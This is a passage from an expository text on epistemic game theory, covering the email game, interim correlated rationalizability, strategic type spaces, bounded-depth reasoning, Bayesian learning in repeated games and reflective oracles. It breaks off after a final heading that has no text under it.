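The universal type space is complete but avoids the paradox because its completeness applies to distributions, not sets. In this space, the closest thing to an assumption is the support of a distribution, roughly the smallest closed set with probability 1. There is a type for every distribution, but by the argument above, no distribution can have $D$ as its support.

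### A fixed point between two players

Abramsky and Zvesper turn the paradox into a positive result. Let $q(x)$ mean that Ann, in state $x$, considers possible some Bob who considers $x$ possible. $D$ is then the set of states where $q$ is false. Now take any property $p$ of Ann's states, and suppose that in state $x_0$ she believes that Bob assumes $p$. The reasoning in steps 2 and 3 shows that

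$$p(x_0) \text{ is true if and only if } q(x_0) \text{ is true.}$$

Since $p$ can be any property, let $p(x)$ be $O(q(x))$, where $O$ is an operation that turns one statement into another. Then $q(x_0)$ is true exactly when $O(q(x_0))$ is, so $q(x_0)$ is a fixed point of $O$. If $O$ is "not", this is a paradox, because "not" has no fixed point.

A fixed-point lemma that F. William Lawvere proved in 1969 covers many arguments of this kind, including Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members and Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Abramsky and Zvesper show that the two-player argument reduces to this lemma. They combine Ann's and Bob's relations into a relation among Ann's states alone, which connects $x$ to $x'$ if Ann, in state $x$, considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers $x'$ possible. The same method works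 with longer chains, such as "Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes…", and only the last link has to be an assumption.

This analysis also shows how to avoid the contradiction. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a model that is complete for formulas without negation. Abramsky and Zvesper build others by restricting which sets of states a player can assume. They begin with one type for each player and repeatedly replace each player's types with all the sets that the player is allowed to assume, continuing past every finite stage if necessary. The process ends when another step adds nothing. If every set is allowed, it never ends, by Cantor's theorem. If only finite sets are allowed, it takes $\omega + \omega$ stages. If the states form a Stone space, a kind of compact space that logicians use to represent theories, and players can assume only closed sets, it takes $\omega$ stages.

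The paradox may not need self-reference. Karimi replaces Ann and Bob with infinite sequences of players, $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ and $B_1, B_2, \ldots$. Each $A_i$ believes that $B_i$ assumes that, for every $j > i$, $A_j$ believes that $B_j$'s assumption is wrong. No belief in the sequence is about itself, but the beliefs cannot all occur together. Karimi models this on Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. Philosophers disagree about whether Yablo's list is covertly circular, and the same doubt applies to Karimi's version.

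### A truth that Ann cannot believe

"Bob assumes $D$" can be true in a model, but the paradox shows that Ann cannot believe it. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, classifies the sentence as unbelievable for Ann. A formula is unbelievable for an agent if no model has a state in which the agent believes it.

The best-known example is Moore's sentence, "$p$ is true and I do not believe $p$". It can be true, but a reflective person cannot believe it. Yamada shows that this depends on the agent having consistent beliefs and positive introspection, meaning that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. Without positive introspection, she can believe Moore's sentence. One example has two states, with $p$ true only in the second, and in each state the agent considers only the other possible. In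 the first state she believes $p$. She also believes that she doesn't believe $p$, because in the second state she considers only the first possible, where $p$ is false.

Weaker assumptions are enough to show that Ann cannot believe "Bob assumes $D$". The derivation above used only the consistency of her beliefs, meaning that she always considers some Bob possible. Yamada concludes that the paradox is still related to Moore's, but that it arises from self-reference of the kind in Russell's paradox.

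He also proves that when there is only one agent and consistency is the only condition on her beliefs, she can believe anything except a contradiction. If a formula is true in some state, one can add a new state in which the agent considers only the original state possible and therefore believes the formula. With Ann and Bob, adding a state in this way can make the new belief false. Suppose Bob assumes $D$ in a state $y$, and we add a state $x'$ in which Ann is certain that he is in $y$. If Bob does not consider $x'$ possible, then Ann is right to think his assumption wrong, so $x'$ belongs to $D$ and he no longer considers every state in $D$ possible. If we change his beliefs so that he does consider $x'$ possible, then $x'$ is not in $D$, and he considers a state outside $D$ possible. In both cases Bob no longer assumes $D$, so Ann's belief that he does is false.

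## How much of a type affects behaviour in a given game

A universal type space keeps every level of a player's beliefs because any level could matter in some game. But Ann is usually playing one particular game, and much of the detail in her type may not affect which actions are reasonable for her in that game. How much of that detail an analyst can safely discard depends mainly on whether the analyst knows the game in advance.

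### The email game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave the best-known example of behaviour that depends on very high levels of belief. Two players play one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which game it is. The single-round dilemma with modified payoffs can serve as a version of this example. As before, a player does better by cooperating if the other is more likely than not to cooperate, except that Bob always does better by defecting if the state is $d$ instead of $c$.

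Suppose the two states are equally likely and Bob knows which is true. In state $d$, no messages are sent. In state $c$, Bob's computer sends Ann a message, her computer automatically confirms it, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own computer sent, and then choose an action.

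1. In state $d$, Bob defects.
2. Suppose Ann receives nothing. Either the state is $d$, which had probability 0.5, or the state is $c$ and the first message failed, which had probability 0.05. She therefore gives $d$ probability 10/11. Since Bob defects in $d$, she should defect.
3. Suppose Bob has sent one message and received no reply. Either his message failed, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and her reply failed, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. He therefore gives probability 10/19 to Ann having received nothing, in which case she defects. This is more than 1/2, so he should defect even though he knows that the state is $c$.
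4. Suppose Ann has received one message, and her confirmation has brought no answer. By the same calculation, she gives probability 10/19 to Bob being in the position described in step 3, so she should defect.

The argument continues for any number of messages. If ten arrive, Ann knows that the state is $c$, Bob knows that she knows, and so on for ten levels, yet neither should cooperate. If $c$ were common knowledge, they could reasonably cooperate and get 3 each instead of 1. More reliable computers would not help, because if each message fails with probability $\varepsilon$, a player waiting for a reply believes with probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$ that their own last message failed, and this is above 1/2 however small $\varepsilon$ is.

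### Interim correlated rationalizability

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, define a general procedure for this kind of reasoning. It is "interim" because it applies to players who already know their own types. In round 0, every action is available to every type. After that, an action of Ann's survives a round if it is a best reply to at least one admissible forecast, which is a probability distribution over the state, Bob's type and Bob's action. Write $R^k(t)$ for the actions that type $t$ has left after round $k$. In round $k+1$, a forecast $\nu$ is admissible for Ann's type $t_A$ if

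- $\nu(\theta, t_B, y) > 0$ only when $y$ is in $R^k(t_B)$, so she expects Bob to use only actions that he still has left;
- $\sum_y \nu(\theta, t_B, y) = \beta_A(t_A)(\theta, t_B)$, so the forecast agrees with her type's beliefs about the state and Bob's type.

The actions that survive every round are interim correlated rationalizable. For the four types from the earlier table, playing the modified dilemma, the procedure runs as follows:

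| Type | After round 0 | After round 1 | After round 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | both actions | both | both |
| $a_2$ | both | both | defect |
| $b_1$ | both | both | both |
| $b_2$ | both | defect | defect |

Type $b_2$ is certain of $d$, so the procedure eliminates cooperation for him in round 1. Type $a_2$ assigns probability 3/4 to $b_2$, so in round 2 she can no longer expect enough cooperation to justify cooperating herself. Type $b_1$ assigns probability 1/2 to $a_2$ and 1/2 to $a_1$, who might still cooperate. He is therefore indifferent at best, but a tie is enough for cooperation to survive. The surviving actions are those used in the two equilibria described earlier, so the procedure does not determine which equilibrium is played.

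In the email game, Bob loses cooperation in round $2n+1$ if his computer has sent $n$ messages, and Ann loses it in round $2n+2$ if hers has. After ten messages have arrived, Bob's computer has sent six and Ann's five, so Bob loses cooperation in round 13 and Ann in round 12.

Dekel and colleagues show that the surviving actions are exactly those consistent with common certainty that the players are rational and that the type space describes their beliefs. Iteratively eliminating strictly dominated actions leaves the same actions, provided the test for dominance allows the same forecasts.

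### Should Bob's action be able to track the state?

Correlation matters even with two players, because an admissible forecast can link Bob's action to the state even though Bob does not know the state. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, retold here with a coin, Ann and Bob agree that the coin is fair and neither sees how it landed. Bob names a side and gets nothing either way. Ann can take 3/5 for certain or accept a gamble that pays 1 if Bob names the side that came up. She may forecast that he always will, which makes the gamble worth 1 to her, so it survives elimination.

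A stricter version, interim independent rationalizability, requires Bob's action to be independent of the state once his type is fixed. If he has only one type, the gamble is worth 1/2 and does not survive. But we can split Bob's type in two without changing anyone's beliefs about the coin at any level. The first type is more likely when the coin lands heads and the second when it lands tails, so that Ann gives probability 2/3 to Bob having the type that matches the coin. If the first type names heads and the second names tails, the gamble is worth 2/3 and survives. Interim independent rationalizability can therefore allow different actions for two types with the same belief hierarchy.

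Allowing the correlation also has odd results. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob can each pay 1 to bet on a fair coin, and if both bet, the loser also pays the winner 3. Ann may forecast that Bob bets only when she will win. She then expects to gain 2 half the time and lose 1 the other half, so betting survives for her, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. Both can therefore expect a profit, even though they lose 2 in total if both bet.

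It is hard to see how Bob could bet in line with a coin he hasn't seen. Dekel and colleagues reply that the forecast describes Ann's uncertainty, not a mechanism. She doesn't know what leads Bob to choose one surviving action over another, so she has no reason to treat his choice as unrelated to the other things she doesn't know. They also consider a compromise that lets players' actions be correlated with one another but not directly with the state. Its predictions would change if we added a bystander whose actions affect nobody's payoff but who Ann thinks knows how the coin landed. The reply about Ann's uncertainty is reasonable for an analyst who knows little about how Bob decides, but less convincing if there is good evidence that nothing connects him to the coin.

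### Why no level can go if the game is unknown

Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same interim correlated rationalizable actions in every game, even if the types come from different type spaces. The actions Ann has left after the first round of elimination depend only on her first-order beliefs, because she may expect Bob to take any action. In round 2 she may expect only the actions Bob has left after round 1. Those depend on his first-order beliefs, so her second-order beliefs are enough. In general, the actions left after round $k$ depend only on the first $k$ levels of the belief hierarchy.

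*Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) also credits Dekel and colleagues with the converse, that types with different hierarchies have different rationalizable actions in at least one game. Bets show roughly why. $a_1$ would buy a ticket that costs 1/2 and pays 1 if $c$ is true, but $a_2$ would not. Bob could then be offered a second ticket that pays if Ann buys the first, and his choice would reveal something about his beliefs about hers. A third ticket could pay Ann if Bob buys the second. An analyst who doesn't know which game will be played therefore can't discard any level of the hierarchy.

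The email game also shows that two hierarchies can be nearly the same for the first ten or twenty levels and still lead to quite different behaviour. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, identify how information structures must be similar for behaviour to be similar. An information structure is a common prior over states and hierarchies. An event is common $p$-belief if everyone gives it probability at least $p$, everyone gives probability at least $p$ to everyone doing so, and so on. Two information structures are close if, under both, it is very likely that players have common $p$-belief, with $p$ near 1, that their hierarchies are close to ones that occur in both. They show that this is the weakest notion of closeness under which equilibrium outcomes vary continuously with the information structure, for a kind of equilibrium that lets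 players correlate their actions.

In the email game, $c$ never becomes common $p$-belief for any $p$ of at least 1/2. If Ann has received nothing, she gives $c$ probability 1/11. If Bob has sent only one message, he gives probability 9/19 to Ann having received it. If Ann has sent only one confirmation, she likewise gives probability 9/19 to Bob having received it. The same reasoning rules out common $p$-belief after any number of messages.

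Bergemann and colleagues also show that every information structure is close, in their sense, to a simple one, in which each player has finitely many types and no two types of a player have the same first-order belief. Higher-order beliefs still affect behaviour in a simple structure, but an analyst can identify a player's type from its first-order belief alone. Ann and Bob's four types have this property, although they lack the common prior that the theorem assumes. So finitely many types are enough for approximate answers even if the game is unknown, but the number needed may be large.

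### The smallest space for one game

Gossner and Veiel instead fix a single game with finitely many players, actions and states of nature. They describe each type by the sequence of action sets it has left after each round of elimination. In the modified dilemma, $a_1$ has the description "both, both, both, …" and $a_2$ has "both, both, defect, defect, …". Under the original payoffs, defection is always better, so every possible type has the description "both, defect, defect, …", and the differences between types in the universal space are irrelevant.

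Spaces of reduced types give a precise way to describe how much of a type affects behaviour in a given game. An ordinary type has one belief, whereas a reduced type can stand for many beliefs. Every belief about the state and the other players' reduced types must lead to some reduced type, and every ordinary type space must map into the reduced space in a way that is consistent with its beliefs. A space with a single reduced type always meets these conditions, so a reduced type must also determine the player's best replies in every round of elimination.

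They prove that one of these spaces is the smallest, in the sense that every other one maps onto it in exactly one way, and they call it the strategic type space of the game. A universal type space is defined similarly, but the maps into it must preserve beliefs at every level, while the maps here can merge beliefs that lead to the same best replies. The types in the strategic type space are exactly the sequences of action sets that interim correlated rationalizability can produce. Each sequence comes from a single belief about the state and the other players' sequences, so Harsanyi's method of replacing a hierarchy with one distribution still works.

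The reduction is large. With just two states of nature, a first-order belief can be any number from 0 to 1, and beliefs at each later level are more complicated. A given game has only countably many sequences, because an action that has dropped out never returns, so each sequence changes only finitely many times.

### A machine for rounds of reasoning

Gossner and Veiel then show that, for each player, a finite automaton generates all of these sequences. Each state has a label, which is a set of actions, and a list of permitted next states. Every infinite path from the initial state gives a sequence of labels, and these sequences are the player's possible descriptions.

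Each step of this reasoning automaton is a round of reasoning that comes before a single choice. Unlike the strategy automata for Tit for Tat and Grim, it does not take Bob's moves as input or output Ann's moves. The label "both" means only that the reasoning has not yet ruled out either action. Where a state has more than one possible successor, Ann's beliefs determine which one follows.

Their first example has two players who choose left or right. In the good state, each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. In the bad state, each gets −1 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and 0 if they differ, so right is better by 1 whatever the other player does. Ann has only right left after a round if

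$$P(\text{bad}) + P(\text{good, and Bob has only right left}) > P(\text{good, and Bob has both left}),$$

where what Bob has left refers to the previous round. Otherwise she keeps both actions. She never has only left, because Bob always has right available and she can forecast that he will use it.

Suppose Ann gives the bad state probability 0.4. She keeps both actions in round 1, because 0.4 is less than 0.6. But if she also gives probability 0.2 to the state being good and "right" being Bob's only remaining action after round 1, then in round 2 the left side of the inequality rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the right side falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so she eliminates the action "left".

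The machine for this game has two states, one labelled "both" and one labelled "right". A path can stay in the first state or move to the second, which it never leaves. Every such path describes some type. For example, suppose type 0 is certain that the state is bad and the other player is also type 0, and each type $t$ above 0 is certain that the state is good and the other player is type $t-1$. Type $t$ then drops left in round $t+1$. Another type is certain that the state is good and the other player is of the same type as itself, and it keeps both actions forever.

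### When the dominant actions differ

In the second example, payoffs in the good state are the same, but in the bad state right is the better action for Ann and left is the better action for Bob, in each case whatever the other does. After round 1, Ann may have only right left and Bob only left. From then on the conditions are:

- Ann has only left if she gives more than 1/2 to the state being good and Bob having only left;
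- Ann has only right if her probability for the bad state, plus that for the state being good and Bob having only right, is more than 1/2;
- Bob has only left if his probability for the bad state, plus that for the state being good and Ann having only left, is more than 1/2;
- Bob has only right if he gives more than 1/2 to the state being good and Ann having only right.

In round 2, something new can happen to Ann only if it is a response to what happened to Bob in round 1, and all that can have happened to him is that he was reduced to left. She can therefore be reduced to left in round 2 but not to right. Likewise, Bob can be reduced to right in round 2 but not to left. In round 3, Ann may respond to a Bob whom round 2 reduced to right, so she can be reduced to right again. The pattern repeats every two rounds, and one machine describes both players:

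| State | Actions left | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ (Ann starts here) | both | $m_2$, right only |
| $m_2$ (Bob starts here) | both | $m_1$, left only |
| right only | right | right only |
| left only | left | left only |

Gossner and Veiel check that types exist for every path. Type 0 is again certain that the state is bad and that it faces type 0. Each type $t$ above 0 is certain that the state is good and assigns probability 2/3 to facing type $t-1$ and 1/3 to facing type $t+1$. From round $t+1$ onwards, Ann's type $t$ has only one remaining action, which is right if $t$ is even and left if $t$ is odd.

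Ann's types 12 and 13 therefore take opposite actions, although both are certain that the state is good and that Bob is certain of it too. The two types differ only at a high level of belief, so high levels matter here as much as they do in the email game. The machine can still be small, because it only has to track whether the number of rounds so far is odd or even.

Ann and Bob's modified dilemma alternates in a similar way. Only Bob has a dominant action in state $d$, so only he can lose cooperation as an option in round 1. Ann can respond in round 2, Bob to her in round 3, and so on. This is why Bob lost cooperation in odd rounds of the email game and Ann in even ones.

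### Why finitely many states are enough

Each state of the machine represents the set of infinite continuations that are still possible after a finite number of rounds, so two beginnings with the same set lead to the same state. Gossner and Veiel have to show that there are only finitely many such sets, even though there are infinitely many beginnings.

Action sets can only shrink, because when Bob has fewer actions left, Ann has fewer admissible forecasts, so she can lose best replies but not gain any. If she starts with three actions, her set changes at most twice. Two beginnings that pass through the same sets can then differ only in how long each set lasts.

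The second step concerns those lengths. To decide whether a sequence is possible, it is enough to look at the first and last rounds of each period without change, the current round and the eventual outcome. For a player with $n$ actions, this is at most $2n+1$ sets of actions. There are finitely many ways to fill in these sets, and so finitely many collections of possible combinations. Moving every chosen round forward by one changes the current collection into another according to a fixed rule, so the collections must eventually repeat. Waiting 7 rounds may therefore have exactly the same effect as waiting 107, and only finitely many effects are possible.

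An analyst can therefore summarise any beginning by the sets it passed through and the effect of each waiting time. There are finitely many summaries, and beginnings with the same summary have the same continuations. In the first example the length of the wait doesn't matter, and in the second only its parity matters. Other games may take longer to settle into a cycle, and the cycle may be longer. The proof doesn't give a practical way to calculate the machine from a table of payoffs, because it starts from the set of all possible outcomes of the elimination process.

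### What the smaller space leaves out

The sequences do not contain Ann's probabilities. In the first example, her description is "both, right, right, …" whether she gives the bad state probability 0.51 or 0.99. An analyst therefore cannot tell from this description what she would pay for a bet on the state or how new evidence would change her beliefs.

A description also does not carry over to another game. Suppose two types of Ann in the modified dilemma give probability 0.6 and 0.9 to a Bob whose cooperation survives every round, and the rest to a Bob who is certain to defect. Both types keep both actions in every round, so their descriptions are identical. In the earlier variant with a payoff of 2.5, cooperating requires a probability of at least 2/3. If Bob's cooperation survives there, the second type keeps cooperation but the first still loses it.

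Interim correlated rationalizability is also the only solution concept for which Gossner and Veiel prove their result. Under the independent version, behaviour can depend on how Ann thinks Bob's action is related to the state, as in the coin example, and a list of available actions does not record this. Gossner and Veiel leave open whether adding a finite amount of information about correlation to each level would be enough. Equilibrium outcomes can also depend on correlation, and equilibrium has no comparable round-by-round procedure to build on.

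The theorem about finite machines covers only games with finitely many actions and states of nature. Gossner and Veiel suggest that the strategic type space may extend to infinite games, but the argument for a finite machine would not extend directly. For example, if firms can choose any price in an interval, a set of surviving prices can shrink infinitely many times.

### Players with a finite depth of reasoning

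A strategic type space simplifies the analyst's description without limiting what the players think about. Bob can still drop an action because of something at his thirteenth level of belief. Another way to simplify the description is to assume that the players have no beliefs beyond some level. A player whose beliefs stop at level $k$ has depth $k$.

An ordinary Harsanyi type can't have a finite depth. It assigns probabilities to the other player's types, and replacing those types with their own beliefs always adds another level. Reducing the details a type has beliefs about doesn't change this, as long as it still assigns probabilities to individual types of the other player.

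In *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Willemien Kets stops the process by letting a type assign probabilities only to groups of the other player's types. In one example, the state is either high or low, and Ann and Bob have four types each with these beliefs:

| Type | Certain that the state is | Certain that the other player's type is in |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | high | $\{t_1, t_2\}$ |
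| $t_2$ | high | $\{t_3, t_4\}$ |
| $t_3$ | low | $\{t_1, t_2\}$ |
| $t_4$ | low | $\{t_3, t_4\}$ |

If Ann is $t_1$, she is certain that the state is high. She is also certain that Bob thinks so, because both of Bob's types in her group do. But one of those types thinks Ann believes the state is high, and the other thinks she believes it is low. Ann gives the pair probability 1 but assigns no probability to either type alone, so she has no third-level belief and her depth is 2. If she instead gave each type probability 1/2, she would have a third-level belief and, since every type would then have one, a belief at every level after that.

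A type of depth 2 must group Bob's types by their first-order beliefs alone, and a type of depth 3 must group them by their first two levels alone. Bob's levels of belief depend in turn on how his own types group Ann's. To avoid a circular definition, Kets starts from a description that does not distinguish any types and builds each finer grouping from a coarser one. When types group each other this way, every type has a hierarchy of definite depth, and every hierarchy, whatever its depth, comes from some type.

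Limiting a type to finite depth discards different information than a strategic type space does. A type of depth 2 has exact probabilities at its first two levels, and they apply to any game. But it omits the third level, even in a game where that level is decisive. In the email game, it takes thirteen rounds of elimination to rule out cooperation for Bob after he has sent six messages. If his beliefs stopped at level 2, it seems he would have no reason to rule it out.

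A player of finite depth can still hold some beliefs at levels beyond that depth. The 2012 version of *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, which calls these models extended type spaces, gives the example of two people who have eye contact. Each believes that they do, believes that the other believes it, and so on. A player of depth 2 can believe the whole list because every statement in it is true in the same situations as one simple statement, that both believe they have eye contact. If the same players each believe that some good is valuable, it doesn't follow that either thinks the other believes it, so no simple statement is equivalent to the higher-level ones. In the level-$k$ models common in experimental work, a player of finite depth cannot reason about any event beyond that depth. These models also usually assume that players think others reason less deeply than they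 do, whereas all the types in Kets's example have the same depth.

The drawback is that no universal space exists for types of every depth. Suppose Ann is certain of the state and does not think about Bob's beliefs. Suppose also that every type of Bob in the model thinks she is right. If we place this model inside a larger one where some types of Bob think she is wrong, Ann would need to give those types probability zero to remain in the same situation, and her depth does not allow it. Kets gives an example in which such a change alters a type's rationalizable actions. An analyst who wants to study such players in all situations therefore has to consider every type space.

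## Whether the other's disposition can be predicted or learned

Players whose reasoning stops at a finite level may fail to foresee what the other will do. A player who reasons without limit may also fail if her beliefs leave out the other's real strategy. Ann's original prior left out Bob's, so she did not foresee that he would defect without provocation in the second round. Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some probability, however small, to the strategy that the other player really uses.

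### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat a game forever and see every move. They know their own payoffs but need not know each other's, and each plays a best reply to a belief about the other's strategy. If both priors contain a grain of truth, then for any small number $\varepsilon$ the players will, with probability 1, reach a round after which

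- each player's forecast of all future play is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth;
- play closely resembles that of an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy.

A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that Ann gives positive probability to every set of infinite plays that has positive probability under the true strategies.

It is easy to see why even a small grain helps if Bob's strategy is deterministic. Let $w$ be Ann's prior probability for it, and let $p_t$ be the probability she gives, just before round $t$, to the move he then makes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the total prior probability of all the strategies that fit his moves so far. His true strategy is always one of them, so

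$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t \geq w.$$

If $w$ is 1/1000, Ann can give Bob's actual move a probability of 1/2 or less in at most nine rounds, because ten such rounds would bring the product below 1/1000. The inequality doesn't limit how late these rounds come, so Bob might cooperate for a million rounds and then defect.

"Learning" here means predicting the moves that Bob will actually make. If Ann and Bob always cooperate, she predicts every move correctly but never finds out whether he is playing Tit for Tat or Grim. Her beliefs about moves that never occur can also stay wrong. Suppose that both players cooperate whatever happens, because each thinks the other is probably Grim. Their strategies are not in equilibrium, since either player could gain by defecting, but they produce the same moves as two Grim strategies, which are in equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore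 concerns the moves played rather than the strategies behind them, and Ann may never discover that she could have exploited Bob.

### A set that contains its own best replies

The theorem does not show where the grain of truth comes from. One natural way to get one is to choose a set of plausible strategies and give each positive probability. For this to work for both players, the best reply to such a prior must also belong to the set. Otherwise, a player who acts on the prior will do something the other has ruled out.

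Kalai and Lehrer give a set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meets this condition. Each strategy cooperates until a deadline, or until somebody defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes ordinary Grim, which has no deadline. Once either player has defected, Ann is certain that Bob will defect forever, so she should too. Before that, she only has to decide when, if ever, to start defecting, and the set contains a strategy for each choice.

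*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that adding Tit for Tat destroys this property. In the earlier calculations with a discount factor of 0.6, if Ann gives Tit for Tat probability 0.9 and nearly all the rest to Grim, she should defect in the first round and cooperate in the second, to find out whether Bob forgives her. No strategy in the enlarged set does this, because Tit for Tat opens with cooperation and all the others defect forever after a defection. If Bob considered only the strategies in the set, he would have given her behaviour probability zero.

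### Nachbar's objection

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that this difficulty is widespread. He asks whether players can both predict each other and choose best replies when their beliefs cover a "neutral" set of strategies. Roughly, a set is neutral if

- it does not depend on the payoffs, and treats the players and their actions alike;
- for every strategy it contains, it also contains trivial variants, such as one that swaps two actions;
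- giving a player more actions does not shrink it;
- for every strategy in it that randomises, it also contains a deterministic strategy that uses only moves the first might make.

Strategies without memory, strategies that remember a fixed number of rounds, and strategies that finite programs can carry out each form a neutral set. Without neutrality, Ann might be able to learn one of Bob's strategies but rule out an equally simple one that differs only in the names of the actions.

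Nachbar shows that no neutral set works for sufficiently impatient players if neither has a weakly dominant action, one that is never worse than the alternatives whatever the other does. This result does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant in a single round. In some games, such as Matching Pennies, the result holds however patient the players are. In that game, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins 1 from Bob if the sides match and loses 1 to him if they differ.

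Suppose the set contains "always heads", "always tails" and "toss a fair coin every round". A player who gives all three positive probability should respond to what the other does, but none of the three strategies does so. Suppose that both players open with heads. Ann's best reply is to keep playing heads, because Bob may be the type who always does. Bob reasons the same way about Ann, so he switches to tails and stays there. Ann sees one head followed by nothing but tails. Of the three strategies, only the coin toss could produce this, so she concludes that Bob is tossing a coin and that heads is as good as tails. She can therefore keep playing heads and lose every remaining round, even though she is playing a best reply to her beliefs.

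### Computable strategies

Perhaps three strategies are too few. Suppose Ann gives positive probability to every strategy a computer program could carry out. This prior is very broad, but no deterministic program is a best reply to it in Matching Pennies, as the following argument shows.

1. Suppose that a deterministic program $s$ is a best reply to Ann's prior.
2. Another program, $s'$, can run $s$ on the moves so far and show the opposite side. It always produces a move because $s$ does, so Ann's prior gives it positive probability.
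3. If Ann used $s$ and Bob used $s'$, she would lose every round. By Kalai and Lehrer's result, she would also learn to predict his moves, and would come to expect to lose almost every future round.
4. She could then do better by tossing a coin. But a best reply must remain one after any history that it can reach and that the prior allows. So $s$ was not a best reply.

Letting the program randomise doesn't help. If a randomising strategy is a best reply, so is any deterministic strategy that uses only moves the randomising one might make, and Nachbar's neutral sets contain at least one such deterministic strategy.

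Ann has a best reply to her prior, but it lies outside the set. The earlier result that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton applies when Ann knows which machine Bob is using. If she is unsure among many, her best reply has to keep track of what she learns about all of them, which makes it more complicated than any of the machines. Adding more complicated strategies to the set makes her best reply even more complicated.

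Ann can't solve the problem by considering every possible strategy either. The set then certainly contains her best reply, but she can no longer learn to predict every strategy in it. For any method of forecasting Bob's next move, there is a strategy that plays heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. If Bob follows that strategy, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

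According to the published version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), the consequence is that each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the result to a wider range of beliefs. Nachbar claims only that caution about the other's strategy cannot guarantee successful prediction, not that players will usually fail to predict each other.

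He also points out that failure can be mild. In fictitious play, an older model of learning, each player assumes that the other chooses randomly with fixed but unknown probabilities, and estimates them from past moves. In Matching Pennies, both players follow a deterministic rule, but each comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin. The overall frequencies of heads and tails still match the equilibrium. In other games, play can cycle in a way that an observer would notice at once but the players never detect.

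### Payoffs that rule out randomising

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *Impossibility of predicting* (2001) gives an impossibility result that does not depend on neutrality. It describes simple games in which players almost never learn to predict one another, even approximately.

In a variant of Matching Pennies, chance adds a small amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff before play begins, and the players learn only their own payoffs. Suppose that Ann now gets 1.003 instead of 1 when both show heads. If she cares only about the current round, she is indifferent between heads and tails only if she thinks Bob will show heads with probability 2/4.003, or about 0.4996. The probability that her belief exactly equals this number is zero. The same argument holds if she also cares about future rounds, though the number is different.

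With probability 1, then, neither player is ever exactly indifferent, so neither has a reason to randomise and both play deterministically. If Ann could predict Bob's moves, she would match them, and if Bob could predict hers, he would avoid matching. They cannot both succeed, so at least one of them must fail either to predict the other or to choose a best reply.

### Ways round the two results

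One reply to Nachbar is that he asks players to learn too much. His players must be able to predict every strategy in the set, including strategies that nobody with sensible beliefs would use. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that optimal play be learnable. Beliefs that meet this weaker condition exist in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This seems a fair response when players know the other is rational, but it gives up some of the caution Nachbar wanted, because Ann may be unable to learn about Bob if he makes mistakes.

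Players could also be slightly less than rational. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about the other's strategy, tests it often against recent moves and adopts a new one when it fails. Ann's prior does not have to include the other player's true strategy, because she can discard a hypothesis that ruled it out. Her strategy only has to be close to a best reply, so she can randomise even when heads is very slightly better than tails, which the players in Foster and Young's argument cannot do.

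### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues keep both exact best replies and broad beliefs. They let strategies randomise in a way that no ordinary program can reproduce.

Two programs that predict each other by simulation may never finish. A method for predicting programs without running them would fail on a program that uses the method to predict its own output and then does the opposite. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano designed a device to handle both problems.

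An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A query to a reflective oracle names a program, an input and a cut-off $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, where the program may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- if the probability is above $p$, the oracle answers yes;
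- if the probability is below $p$, the oracle answers no;
- if the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The last rule removes the contradiction. Take a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always output 1 if the oracle always answered no, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule then allows the oracle to answer at random.

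No other frequency would work. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$, and a random answer is permitted only if this equals the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1/3, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 2/3. This is in effect a game of Matching Pennies between the program and the oracle, and randomising resolves the conflict as it does between two players.

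Some programs can run forever without producing an output. Suppose one outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for cut-offs below 0.3 and no for those above 0.5, but either answer is allowed in between. The point where its answers change gives the program a definite probability of outputting 1, as if it always finished. No computer program can separate all the programs that always produce a move from those that do not. With the oracle, Ann does not need to separate them, because every program yields a prediction and can go on her list of possible strategies for Bob.

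### How the set comes to contain its own best replies

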